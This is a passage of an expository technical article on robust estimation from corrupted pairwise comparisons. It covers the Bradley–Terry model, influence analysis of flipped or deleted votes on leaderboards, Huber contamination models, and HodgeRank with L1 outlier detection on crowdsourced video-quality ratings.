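# Robust estimation from corrupted and adversarial pairwise comparisons

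## The Bradley–Terry model and the ways comparison data are corrupted

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of the form "A is better than B". Tournaments produce such judgements, and researchers collect them where quality is hard to put on a scale, as with wines, fonts, exam scripts or chatbot answers. The usual tool for turning the judgements into a ranking or a set of scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one number and uses two items' numbers to calculate the chance that one beats the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in training reward models, which score candidate responses from large language models, and in ranking finished language models on leaderboards.

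Robust estimation from pairwise comparisons deals with data in which some judgements are wrong for reasons other than ordinary chance. A crowd worker may click without looking, or misread the question and answer backwards. A seller may buy votes, and an attacker may poison a training set. The aim is to determine how far such data can move the scores and what an estimator can still recover. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) began the study of adversarial corruption under the Bradley–Terry model in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, motivated by fake accounts, fake reviews and click fraud.

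### The model, its likelihood and the comparison graph

An item is anything that a ranking puts in order: a video, a product, a language model, a single response. A rater is any source of comparisons, whether a crowd worker, a voter or another AI model acting as judge. The Bradley–Terry model gives item i a score θᵢ, which may be any real number, and sets the probability that i beats j at

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

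With the weight wᵢ = exp(θᵢ), the same probability is wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ), so the odds on i against j are wᵢ to wⱼ. Equal scores mean even chances. A gap of 0.405, which is ln 1.5, means odds of three to two, and a gap of 2.197 means nine to one. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes none of them. Analysts therefore fix one score at zero or make the scores sum to zero.

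Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Some researchers call it BTL, adding an L for Duncan Luce, who derived it from an axiom about choice.

The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that some rater compared. If the graph splits into two unconnected pieces, the scores are not identifiable (the data do not determine them uniquely), because no number of comparisons within the pieces fixes the scores in one relative to those in the other.

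Let cᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j, and mᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ + cⱼᵢ the number of times the two met. If outcomes are independent, the log-likelihood of a set of scores is, up to a constant,

ℓ(θ) = Σ over pairs (cᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + cⱼᵢ ln pⱼᵢ).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that maximizes ℓ. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite estimate exists if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. An item that won all its comparisons violates this condition, and its score diverges to infinity. In an otherwise well-connected graph, one recorded loss makes the score finite, and an adversary who deletes that loss makes it infinite again.

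The model also assumes a single underlying order. Rock–Paper–Scissors has none, and Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Honest preferences may also be cyclic, so a poor fit does not prove that the data are corrupted.

### The score equation and the Borda count

Differentiating ℓ with respect to θᵢ and setting the result to zero gives one equation for each item, known as the score equation:

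Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ.

The left side is the number of wins item i recorded, and the right side is the number expected under the fitted scores, given the opponents i met. Hamilton and colleagues call this equality the retrodictive criterion. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits a 1979 derivation of it to Stephen Fienberg.

Outcomes enter the equation only through each item's total wins, so two data sets with the same schedule and the same win totals yield identical scores, even if individual results differ. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win, so the estimate does not change. Corruption can therefore distort the scores only by changing win totals or the schedule.

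In a balanced design every pair meets the same number of times, say m. Let Wᵢ be item i's total wins, and credit every item with the half win per round that it would expect against itself. The score equation then reads

Wᵢ / m + ½ = F(θᵢ), where F(t) = Σⱼ σ(t − θⱼ), summed over all items.

F is the same strictly increasing function for every item, so an item with more wins must have a higher score, and the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by total wins. This total is called the Borda count, after the voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on a ballot. The argument requires σ to be strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces σ with a curve that may be flat in places, so two items with different scores can have equal sums of win probabilities.

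Balance matters just as much, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) stresses in its proof of the equivalence. Suppose A and B meet 100 times and A wins 60, while B also meets a weak item C 100 times and wins 90. B has more wins than A (130 to 60) and a higher win rate (65 per cent to 60), but the Bradley–Terry estimate puts A above B by 0.405 because B's extra wins came against a weak opponent. This correction for opponent strength is the reason to prefer the model to counting wins when raters do not compare every pair equally often. It also means that the effect of a corrupted vote depends on where it falls in the comparison graph.

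### The influence of one comparison

The influence of a comparison is the approximate change in an estimated score when that comparison's weight changes. To derive it, we write each comparison as a vector x with +1 for one of the two items, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. Let y be 1 if the item marked +1 won and 0 if it lost, and let p be the fitted probability that y = 1. The score equations are then Σ x(y − p) = 0, summed over all comparisons.

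Now count one comparison t times instead of once, so that its term becomes t·x(y − p), and let t vary. The scores must shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating at t = 1 gives

x(y − p) − H·(dθ/dt) = 0, and hence dθ/dt = H⁻¹x(y − p),

where H = Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ measures the curvature of the log-likelihood. (One score stays fixed at zero, so that H has an inverse.) Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use the formula for three kinds of tampering. Adding a comparison moves the scores by about H⁻¹x(y − p), and deleting one moves them by the same amount the other way. A label flip, which exchanges the recorded winner and loser, amounts to deleting the true record and adding the false one. For a comparison that the +1 item won, the deletion contributes −(1 − p)H⁻¹x and the addition −pH⁻¹x. The sum is −H⁻¹x,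 whatever p was.

So a flip always has the full effect, while deleting a win has only a fraction 1 − p of it, where p is the fitted probability of that win. Deleting a win between equals does half as much as flipping it, and deleting a favourite's win at p = 0.9 does a tenth as much. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 expert comparisons of language models' answers, changing the top-ranked model took 92 deletions or 46 flips. In WebDev Arena, where visitors compare web applications written by models, it took 179 deletions or 12 flips.

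The residual y − p is at most 1 in size, so a comparison can have a large influence only through H⁻¹x, which depends on the graph and the fitted probabilities, not on who won the match. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the conductance between its two items, and H⁻¹x gives the voltages when one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j. The largest voltage difference is between i and j, and it equals the effective resistance between them. Flipping one match between i and j therefore changes the gap between any two items' scores by at most about that resistance.

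Resistance is high where the graph is thin, for example around an item with few comparisons. Han and colleagues show that if each pair meets at most once and the graph is well connected overall, the resistance between items i and j is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ and dⱼ are their numbers of opponents and each comparison has conductance 1. In H, a comparison between evenly matched items has conductance 1/4, so the resistance is four times as large. If two items each have 1,000 evenly matched opponents, flipping a comparison between them moves their gap by about 0.008. With ten opponents each, the gap moves by roughly 0.8, enough to turn even odds into odds of better than two to one.

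Lopsided matches also add little to the conductance between two items. A hundred comparisons at even odds contribute 25, while a hundred at 99 to 1 contribute about 1. Two groups of items may each have many comparisons within them but few between them. A cut is a division of the items into two groups, together with the edges that cross it. The cut attack rewrites those edges, which shifts all the scores in one group together relative to those in the other.

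Effective resistance also governs sampling error in uncorrupted data. In the bound that Han and colleagues prove for the error in an estimated gap, the part specific to the pair grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two items. So the items with the least certain scores are, broadly, also the ones that a few bad votes can move furthest. But a few flips can also reverse two items with precise scores, even in dense data, if the gap between them is tiny. The number of flips needed is roughly that gap divided by the influence of one flip.

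### Two worked examples

Suppose raters compare A and B 100 times, and A wins 60. The estimated gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405 in A's favour. Flipping ten of A's wins ties them at 50–50, and flipping an eleventh puts B ahead 51–49. An adversary who can only delete comparisons has to remove 21 of A's wins to put B ahead, leaving A with 39 wins to B's 40.

The influence formula comes close to both figures. Here H is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, so a flip moves the gap by 1/24, or 0.042, and the formula predicts that 9.7 flips will close it, where the exact number is ten. A deletion moves the gap by 0.4/24, or 0.017, so the formula predicts a tie after about 24 deletions, where the exact number is 20. This prediction is too high because the formula holds the curvature and the residual fixed, although each deletion lowers H and slightly raises the residual of A's remaining wins. Oyarhoseini and colleagues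 correct for the change in curvature by dividing a deletion's influence by 1 − h, where h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x is the comparison's leverage. They also refit the model after choosing which votes to change. A flip needs no such correction, because no outcome appears in H.

More data would not have protected A. With 6,000 wins and 4,000 losses, flipping 1,001 results would reverse the order, again just over a tenth of the comparisons. The sampling error would be a tenth as large, but the share of comparisons an adversary must control would still be p − ½.

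In the other example, A and B never play each other. Each plays only C, 100 times, and A wins 60 while B wins 55. Relative to C, A's score is ln(60/40) = 0.405 and B's is ln(55/45) = 0.201, so A leads B by 0.205. Flipping six of A's wins over C changes A's record to 54–46 and lowers its score to ln(54/46) = 0.160, which is below B's. B played in none of the flipped matches, so an audit of B's matches alone would not detect the corruption. Reversing the ranking by deletion instead requires removing twelve of A's wins.

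The damage can also affect items other than A. If twenty more items had been compared only with A and one another, the six flips would have lowered all twenty scores by the same 0.245, because those scores would be estimated relative to A's.

### Contamination models, from weak to strong

A contamination model is a set of assumptions about what an adversary may change, how much of it, and what the adversary knows. The corruption fraction is the share that may be corrupt. Its unit matters because corrupting a tenth of the comparisons is different from corrupting a tenth of the edges in the graph or a tenth of the raters. The table lists the main models for comparison data, roughly in order of strength.

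| Contamination model | What can go wrong | What the limit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Each outcome reverses with the same probability ε, independently of the rest | Comparisons |
| Sparse outliers | A few outcomes, anywhere in the data, are wrong by any amount | Comparisons |
| Bad raters of a known type | Some raters guess, or always answer backwards | Raters |
| Adversarial choice of pairs | Every answer is honest, but an adversary decides which pairs raters compare | Added comparisons |
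| Arbitrary changes | An adversary who has seen the data adds, deletes and rewrites | Comparisons or edges |
| Byzantine raters | Some raters answer in any way at all, in collusion, knowing the other votes and the algorithm | Raters |

Under random flips a true win probability p turns into

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p + ε(1 − 2p).

The corruption changes p − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). If ε is below one half, every pair's margin therefore shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign. With ε = 0.1, a true win probability of 60 per cent becomes 58 per cent, and the log-odds gap falls from 0.405 to 0.323. In a balanced design, each item's expected surplus of wins over losses shrinks by the same factor, so the whole ranking is preserved apart from sampling noise.

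This protection can fail in an unbalanced design, even without an adversary. Random flips shrink every win probability's margin over one half by the same proportion, but they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose A beats C nine times in ten, a score gap of 2.197, while B beats D and D beats C with a gap of 1 each. No other pairs are compared. B's true lead over C is 2, so A leads B by 0.197. Flipping 10% of outcomes at random reduces the gap between A and C to 1.516 and the other two gaps to 0.776 each, which puts B ahead of C by 1.552. With unlimited data, the fitted model therefore ranks B above A, although every pair that raters compared directly keeps its order.

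In the sparse-outlier setting, errors need not be spread evenly across comparisons. Most outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry model but a few do not, and the analyst doesn't know which ones or how wrong they are. If these outliers are concentrated in a part of the comparison graph with few edges, they can do far more harm than the same number scattered at random.

When raters err in a known way, the pooled data can look exactly like random flips. If a share q of the votes comes from people who guess, each win probability p becomes (1 − q)p + q/2, the same as under random flips with ε = q/2. If a share r comes from people who answer backwards, it becomes p + r(1 − 2p). But each rater gives many answers, so an analyst who can link answers to raters may discard a guesser's answers. If someone reliably answers backwards, reversing their answers is better than discarding them, because it restores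 all the information.

An adversary who controls only which pairs are compared leaves the outcomes uncorrupted but changes the schedule, and therefore H and the weight of each result. In regression terms, the pair is the covariate and the winner is the response, so a corrupt schedule corresponds to corrupt covariates and corrupt outcomes to corrupt responses. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies clean covariates with responses that may be corrupted in a way that depends on those covariates. This corresponds to the opposite case, in which the pairs are chosen honestly but raters lie about the winners.

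Arbitrary changes remove both protections. The adversary in Agarwal and colleagues' model knows all the truthful data and the true weights, and can then insert, delete or alter a fraction of the edges, where an edge holds all the comparison results for one pair. Byzantine raters have the same knowledge and freedom, but can change only their own votes. If every rater casts equally many votes, an adversary with arbitrary control of a given share of comparisons can do anything that the same share of Byzantine raters can. Byzantine raters belong at the end of the list when nothing limits how many votes one rater casts, because a small share of raters may then supply a large share of the data.

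### Huber contamination and the cost of a targeted attack

Most of these models descend from one that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. In Huber's ε-contamination model the data come from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of interest and Q is any other distribution. Each observation is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from Q. In the original paper P was normal, ε was known and Q was unknown, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), which adds that such an adversary can put observations in but cannot take any out.

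Later work gives the adversary more power. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes a model in which the data may come from any distribution within ε of P in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε. This also allows genuine observations to be removed. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models by what the adversary knows. A Huber adversary picks Q in advance, and the bad points are drawn independently from it. An oblivious adversary also commits before seeing the sample, but may coordinate the bad points. Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the full sample before choosing which εn points to replace, and with what.

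For the record of 60 wins to 40, the fraction of corrupted comparisons needed to reverse the result depends on the type of corruption. Random flips at any rate below one half leave A's win probability above one half if it is truly 60 per cent. A Huber adversary can choose Q so that A always loses, which lowers A's win probability to 0.6(1 − ε). This falls below one half once ε exceeds one sixth. A strong adversary needs to corrupt just over one tenth of the comparisons, because it can see which ones A won and change only those. A Huber adversary needs a larger fraction because it replaces genuine outcomes at random, and four in ten of those were already losses for A.

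Random flips are easy to withstand because they fall on A's losses as well as its wins, so much of the damage cancels. A targeted adversary changes only the wins of the item it wants to demote and, in a larger graph, picks those that most affect the gap in question. This is why the worst-case vote removal studied in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) can overturn a leaderboard that random removal mostly leaves unchanged.

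How much the adversary gains from seeing the data depends on the task. For estimating the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution, Canonne and colleagues report that the analyst needs a sample of the same order against oblivious and strong adversaries. For testing whether the mean is zero, they prove that the strong adversary can force a strictly larger sample, so keeping the data secret would be a partial defence against poisoning. They also give evidence that this advantage disappears when the test must run in reasonable time. These results don't automatically carry over to rankings, and in the 60–40 record, seeing the data clearly helps the attacker.

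Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, illustrates the classical theory with the average of a list of numbers. An adversary can move the mean arbitrarily far by changing a single entry. The median of n draws from a normal distribution, with a small fraction η corrupted, has an error of order at most 1/√n + η. The 1/√n term vanishes as n grows, but the η term remains, just as the one-tenth threshold remained when the record grew from 100 comparisons to 10,000.

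Comparison data differ from that setting in that each comparison records only a winner and a loser, so nobody can submit an extreme outcome. A false vote looks exactly like a true one, and trimming the largest values, the obvious remedy for a list of numbers, doesn't help. With a single pair there is no remedy at all. Suppose that, in the limit of unlimited data, each item wins half of the recorded comparisons, and up to one sixth of the record may be Huber contamination. The true win probability could then be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, and no estimator can narrow the range. Evidence against a false vote has to come from other comparisons: the rest of the rater's answers, repeated judgements of the same pair, or chains of results elsewhere in the graph that imply a different gap.

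## Finding outliers in video-quality ratings with HodgeRank and an L1 penalty

Suppose most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them, and an analyst can measure the conflict without knowing which votes are wrong. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes HodgeRank, a method that splits comparison data into a ranking and a remainder made up of such cycles. Qianqian Xu, Yuan Yao and colleagues later used the remainder to look for bad votes in studies of video quality.

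Their main data set is PC-VQA, short for paired-comparison video quality assessment. *HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* describes how Xu, Huang and colleagues collected it. They took ten reference videos and 15 distorted versions of each from a public database, and asked observers which of two versions of the same video looked better. Each reference gives 16 videos and 120 pairs, so a complete round takes 1,200 comparisons, or at least ten hours of viewing. They split the rounds into half-hour sessions because observers who lose patience may start to answer at random. The 209 observers made 41,800 comparisons. The researchers discarded inconsistent and invalid answers and kept 38,400, exactly 32 for every pair. They had therefore cleaned the data once before outlier detection began.

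### HodgeRank and the cyclic part of the data

HodgeRank fits scores by least squares instead of maximum likelihood. Let Y be +1 if a rater preferred i to j and −1 if the rater preferred j. The method picks scores s that sum to zero and minimize

Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ − Y)², summed over all comparisons.

These scores are on a different scale from the Bradley–Terry scores θ. A gap sᵢ − sⱼ predicts the average of Y, which is the share of raters preferring i minus the share preferring j, so a gap of 0.4 predicts a 70–30 split. Fitting the log-odds of each pair's split in the same way approximates the Bradley–Terry scores. When every pair meets equally often, the solution is a shifted and rescaled Borda count. In one PC-VQA reference, video 1 won 443 comparisons and lost 37, so its score is (443 − 37)/(32 × 16) = 0.793.

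A three-item example shows how least squares handles a cycle. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C and 90 per cent prefer A to C. The average answers are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 fit them exactly. If bad votes cut A's share against C from 90 to 30 per cent, A still leads B by 0.4 and B still leads C by 0.4, but C now leads A by 0.4. Leads computed from scores always add up to zero around the loop, but these add up to 1.2, a sum that Jiang and colleagues call the curl. Least squares spreads it evenly, 0.4 to each pair. That accounts for each pair's entire lead, so all three items tie even though only one pair had bad votes.

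The average answers on any comparison graph split in the same way, into a part that some set of scores reproduces exactly and a cyclic part, in which each item's leads and deficits cancel. The cyclic part is the sum of curl, which appears in triangles, and a harmonic part, which runs around longer loops that no triangles fill. Jiang and colleagues interpret a large curl with a small harmonic part as a sign that the order of items ranked close together is doubtful but the order of items ranked far apart is sound. The harmonic part can arise only when some pairs are missing, so the complete PC-VQA data have none.

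A curl in one triangle shows that there is an error, but not which comparison is wrong. In the example, changing any one of the three averages by 1.2 would restore consistency. Suppose raters also compare a fourth item, D, with the other three, and those results are sound. Triangles ABC and ACD then have a curl, while ABD and BCD have none. This points to A–C, the only pair in both triangles with a curl. Each further item compared with all the others adds another triangle containing each existing pair, and so another check on that pair.

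Honest votes can produce cycles too. Jiang and colleagues note that majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent (Condorcet's paradox), and that one person can produce a cycle by judging on several criteria.

### Checking raters for transitivity

An older check, the transitivity satisfaction rate, screens raters by the share of their triples of videos that contain no cycle. A perfectly consistent rater scores 1, and someone who guesses scores about 0.75, since only two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cyclic. The check requires each rater to have judged every pair, which few crowd workers do.

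Xu and colleagues replace the transitivity rate with the cyclic share of a rater's answers, Σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − Y)² / ΣY², where the scores are computed from that rater's answers alone. This measure works when pairs are missing and also counts long loops. Among ten observers of one reference video, two had much higher values than the rest, and their records suggested carelessness or a noisy environment. Both measures test consistency, but consistent answers may still be false. For example, a rater who reverses every answer of a perfectly consistent rater also has a transitivity rate of 1.

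### An error term for every comparison

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Evaluation for Quality of Experience in Crowdsourcing*, moved from screening raters to screening single votes, and Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) added theory and a faster algorithm in *Robust Statistical Ranking*. They assume that

Y = sᵢ − sⱼ + γ + ε,

where ε is ordinary noise and γ is an extra error, zero for most comparisons and large for a few. Every comparison has its own γ. (The same device later reappeared in the training of reward models.) With no restriction, the γ terms could absorb all the data and leave the scores undetermined. The researchers therefore add an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each γ, and minimize

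½ Σ (Y − (sᵢ − sⱼ) − γ)² + λ Σ |γ|.

Regression with this kind of penalty is known as the LASSO. It sets most of the penalized terms to exactly zero.

To see what the penalty does, hold the scores fixed and write r for the residual Y − (sᵢ − sⱼ). The best γ is zero if |r| ≤ λ. Otherwise it is r moved towards zero by λ. Substituting it back gives a cost for each comparison of

r²/2 if |r| ≤ λ, and λ|r| − λ²/2 if |r| > λ.

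This is Huber's loss, the standard loss function of robust regression, which is why the method is called Huber-LASSO. Under least squares, a comparison's influence on the scores grows in proportion to its residual, but Huber's loss caps that influence at λ.

The problem separates into two steps. Stack the answers into a vector Y and let each row of a matrix X hold +1 for one item and −1 for the other, so that Xs lists the score gaps. Let the columns of U₂ be an orthonormal basis for the cyclic data. Since score gaps have no cyclic part, U₂ᵀX = 0, and multiplying by U₂ᵀ removes the scores from the problem. The first step is then to choose γ to minimize

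½ ‖U₂ᵀY − U₂ᵀγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁,

which means looking for a few errors that account for most of the cyclic part. The second step fits the scores by least squares to the corrected answers Y − γ. At the level of single votes, two raters who disagree about one pair already form a cycle, A over B over A, so the first step also uses disagreement within pairs.

Everyone who gave the same answer on the same pair has the same residual and therefore the same γ. This reduces the number of error terms for one reference video from 3,840 to at most 240, but it also means that when a careless vote and a considered one agree on a pair, the fit flags both or neither. The rater's identity matters only if the analyst later drops raters with many flagged votes, as the 2013 paper suggests.

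### Choosing λ and removing the bias

The method treats a comparison as an outlier when its residual exceeds λ. Huber's rule sets λ to 1.35 times the standard deviation of the noise, which is estimated together with the scores. Xu and colleagues found that this rule works only if outliers are rare enough. Ordinary cross-validation is unstable because leaving out a comparison also removes all information about its γ. Xu and colleagues instead hold out random combinations of the cyclic data, each of which involves nearly every comparison. This also fails if outliers are numerous and small.

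They advise lowering λ gradually from a very high value and recording the order in which the γ terms become nonzero. Comparisons that appear early are the most suspect, and the analyst may drop, say, the first 5 per cent. When answers are ±1 and λ = 1, a vote against the fitted order always exceeds the limit because its residual is 1 plus the gap, while a vote that agrees with the order exceeds it only if the gap is above 2.

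The LASSO estimate is biased even when it flags the right comparisons. The penalty shrinks each nonzero γ toward zero by λ, so part of the error stays in the corrected data and still biases the scores. One remedy, called LASSO+L2, is to delete the flagged comparisons and refit by least squares.

Linearized Bregman Iteration is a faster alternative that reduces the bias in a single run. It keeps a running total z of each comparison's residual, adding a small multiple Δt of the residual at every step. γ stays at zero while |z| is below 1. Once |z| passes 1, the algorithm sets γ to κ times the excess. With a large κ, γ soon absorbs nearly the whole residual, so the comparison has almost no effect on the scores. A residual of size r takes a time of about 1/r to reach the threshold, so comparisons with the largest residuals cross it first, and elapsed time acts like 1/λ. The analyst has to stop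 the run before comparisons with only ordinary noise cross it too.

The iteration can handle much larger problems. In one test the researchers reconstructed an image of 29,322 pixels from 346,737 differences in brightness between nearby pixels, a tenth of which had gross errors. None of the LASSO packages they tried could handle the problem. The iteration recovered the image with an error of 0.17 per cent, compared with 1.66 per cent for least squares.

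### Conditions for finding the right comparisons

*Robust Statistical Ranking* proves that the first step identifies the outliers under three conditions. Let S be the set of truly corrupted comparisons, Sᶜ the rest, m the number of comparisons, n the number of items, and l = m − n + 1 the dimension of the cyclic data. Ψ denotes U₂ᵀ, and Ψ_S denotes its columns indexed by S.

The restricted eigenvalue condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of Ψ_SᵀΨ_S / l to be positive. This means that every nonzero pattern of errors on the corrupted comparisons must have a cyclic component. A corrupted comparison that is the only link between two parts of the graph violates this condition because it belongs to no cycle.

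Irrepresentability requires, for some η between 0 and 1,

‖Ψ_SᶜᵀΨ_S(Ψ_SᵀΨ_S)⁻¹‖∞ ≤ 1 − η.

The condition requires that the cyclic trace of a sound comparison not too closely resemble a combination of the traces of corrupted ones. If raters compare every pair of n items once and a single result is corrupt, the left side of the condition is 1/(n − 2). For three items this is 1, so the condition fails, as it should, because one triangle of comparisons isn't enough to identify which result is corrupt. The value falls to 1/2 for four items and 1/14 for sixteen. Large, well-connected random graphs meet the condition easily if outliers are sparse.

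Under these two conditions and a large enough λ, the method flags no sound comparison, with probability at least 1 − 2/m. The smallest |γ| in S must also exceed a bound proportional to λ for the method to catch every corrupted comparison. This requirement is hard to meet with votes, because a label flip changes Y by exactly 2. For the 3,840 comparisons of one reference video, the theorem requires λ, and hence every outlier, to be at least 5.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. That standard deviation must therefore be below 0.35, which corresponds to honest raters agreeing about 97 per cent of the time on every pair, whereas real raters of similar videos often split almost evenly. Xu and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty in 2013 and reported that cross-validation on such data tends to select either all of the outliers or none.

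Their simulation avoids the problem by drawing a random order of 16 items, generating comparisons that always follow it, and reversing a random share of them, so every honest vote is correct. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed vote looks more suspect than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The table gives averages over 20 runs of the LASSO.

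| Votes reversed | AUC with 1,000 comparisons | AUC with 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 30% | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

Linearized Bregman Iteration did about as well, reaching 0.909 with 40 per cent of votes flipped and 1,000 comparisons. At 50 per cent, the votes carry no information about the order, so no method could succeed. Below that level, more data help a great deal because the honest votes all agree with one another. But the flips are random, and random flips leave the order intact in a balanced design. The simulation shows that the method can find bad votes when honest raters never disagree, but it provides little evidence about targeted corruption.

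### Flagged votes and changed ranks in the real data

Nobody knows which PC-VQA votes were bad, so the researchers could only inspect the votes that the method flagged. For the first reference video, the top 5 per cent of suspect votes all preferred a lower-ranked video to a higher-ranked one, and the most suspect votes were those with the widest gaps between the two videos. The LASSO and the Bregman iteration flagged almost the same votes.

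Dropping them changed the order only among close competitors. Least squares had put video 3 in tenth place and video 12 in eleventh, with scores of −0.223 and −0.250. LASSO+L2 and the Bregman iteration swapped them, while the biased Huber-LASSO scores kept the old order. The swap probably happened because video 3 had won 25 comparisons against the five best videos and video 12 only eight, so deleting upsets removed more of video 3's wins. Raters who compared the two directly preferred video 12 by 21 votes to 11, which supports the change.

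For another reference, *River Bed*, removing 5 per cent of the votes produced two orderings that contradict the direct votes. It put video 10 above video 15, although raters had preferred 15 by 20 votes to 12, and video 11 above video 2, although they had preferred 2 by 18 to 14. Either the rest of the graph corrected misleading direct votes or the deletions made the ranking less accurate, and the data are not enough to determine which.

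The researchers checked one such case with new raters. It comes from PC-IQA, a similar study of still images in which 186 observers made 23,097 comparisons over the internet. Seven raters preferred image 10 to image 2 and four preferred image 2, but image 2 ranked higher in the cleaned data. When 20 more people judged the pair carefully in a laboratory, 80 per cent chose image 2. This is good evidence for the method, but only on this pair. Xu and colleagues attribute the split to attention, because image 2 is blurred and image 10 has blocky artefacts in the background, so the answer depends on where a rater looks. They note that this kind of disagreement, unlike noise, does not fade as the sample grows. The flagged votes may therefore reflect a different standard of quality rather than carelessness.

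Sports results show even more clearly that an outlier need not be false. Xu and colleagues applied the method to the points margins of all 1,230 games of the 2010–11 NBA basketball season and flagged 13 as outliers. Four were defeats of the Hawks by 32 to 41 points. Dropping the 13 games raised the Hawks from 18th to 15th, even though those four defeats were real. In tennis, the eight most suspect results were all wins by lower-ranked players, including Nikolay Davydenko's over Rafael Nadal. Some upsets should occur under the Bradley–Terry model, and deleting them exaggerates the differences between players. The PC-VQA scores also spread out after the 5 per cent cut, with the best video's score rising from 0.793 to 0.869 and the worst one's falling from −0.723 to −0.833.

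### Later versions

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, replaced the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of outliers. Their algorithms fit the scores, set aside the votes with the largest residuals, refit and repeat. If the analyst supplies the number of outliers, this method runs about 30 to 90 times faster than the LASSO. An adaptive version that estimates the number is three to eight times faster than the LASSO. It starts by removing three-quarters of the votes that contradict the least-squares order, then raises the number removed by 3 per cent at a time until it has removed as many votes as contradict the current order.

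For the first PC-VQA reference, the adaptive version flagged 716 votes as outliers, or 19 per cent of the total. That is far too many to blame on carelessness, since the researchers had already screened the data. By this definition, the losing votes in every close pair are outliers. The LASSO, set to flag about the same number, could even flag the winning votes. Raters had preferred video 4 to video 3 by 17 votes to 15, but the LASSO flagged the 17 because its scores put video 3 higher. The adaptive version flagged the 15 and ranked video 4 higher.

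Other work changed the underlying model. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) combines a common ranking with effects particular to individual raters, so that a consistent difference in taste need not count as error. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels*, by Fu, Hospedales and colleagues, covers models that predict properties such as how interesting an image is. *Deep Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction in Crowdsourcing* (2019) pursues the same goal with deep learning and criticizes the usual practice of removing outliers before training a predictor as a separate step.

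### Corruption that creates no cycles

All of these searches start from conflict in the data, so an adversary can escape them by avoiding conflict. Suppose the false votes shift the pairs' average answers by exactly the gaps Xd that some change d in the scores would produce. Since U₂ᵀXd = 0, the shift adds no cyclic component, and the averages are the same as if the true scores were s + d. Agarwal and colleagues studied how much of this kind of corruption a comparison graph can withstand, and other researchers have designed attacks on HodgeRank itself.

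The same three items have 100 honest votes on each pair, split 70–30 for A over B, 70–30 for B over C and 90–10 for A over C. An adversary who wants C to win flips 50 of the votes for B over C and 50 of those for A over C. C then beats B by 80 to 20 and A by 60 to 40. The averages contain no cycle, and least squares fits them perfectly and ranks C first.

Votes within each pair still disagree, but the 90 votes with the largest residuals are now all honest. The 20 remaining votes for B over C have residuals of 1.6, the 30 votes for B over A have 1.4, and the 40 remaining votes for A over C have 1.2. No false vote has a residual above 0.8. An analyst who lowers λ step by step would therefore delete honest votes first, and C's lead would grow.

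## Crowd workers who guess, answer backwards or collude

The outlier methods of Xu and colleagues ignore who cast each vote. But a crowd worker usually answers dozens of questions, which together provide more information than any single answer. A worker who agrees with the consensus half the time is probably guessing, and one who contradicts it nine times in ten has probably misread the instructions. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the Bradley–Terry model with a method called Crowd-BT, which estimates each rater's reliability together with the items' scores.

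### Crowd-BT

Crowd-BT gives each rater a reliability η between 0 and 1, the probability that the rater reports a preference as it is and not reversed. If the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j is p, the rater reports i over j with probability

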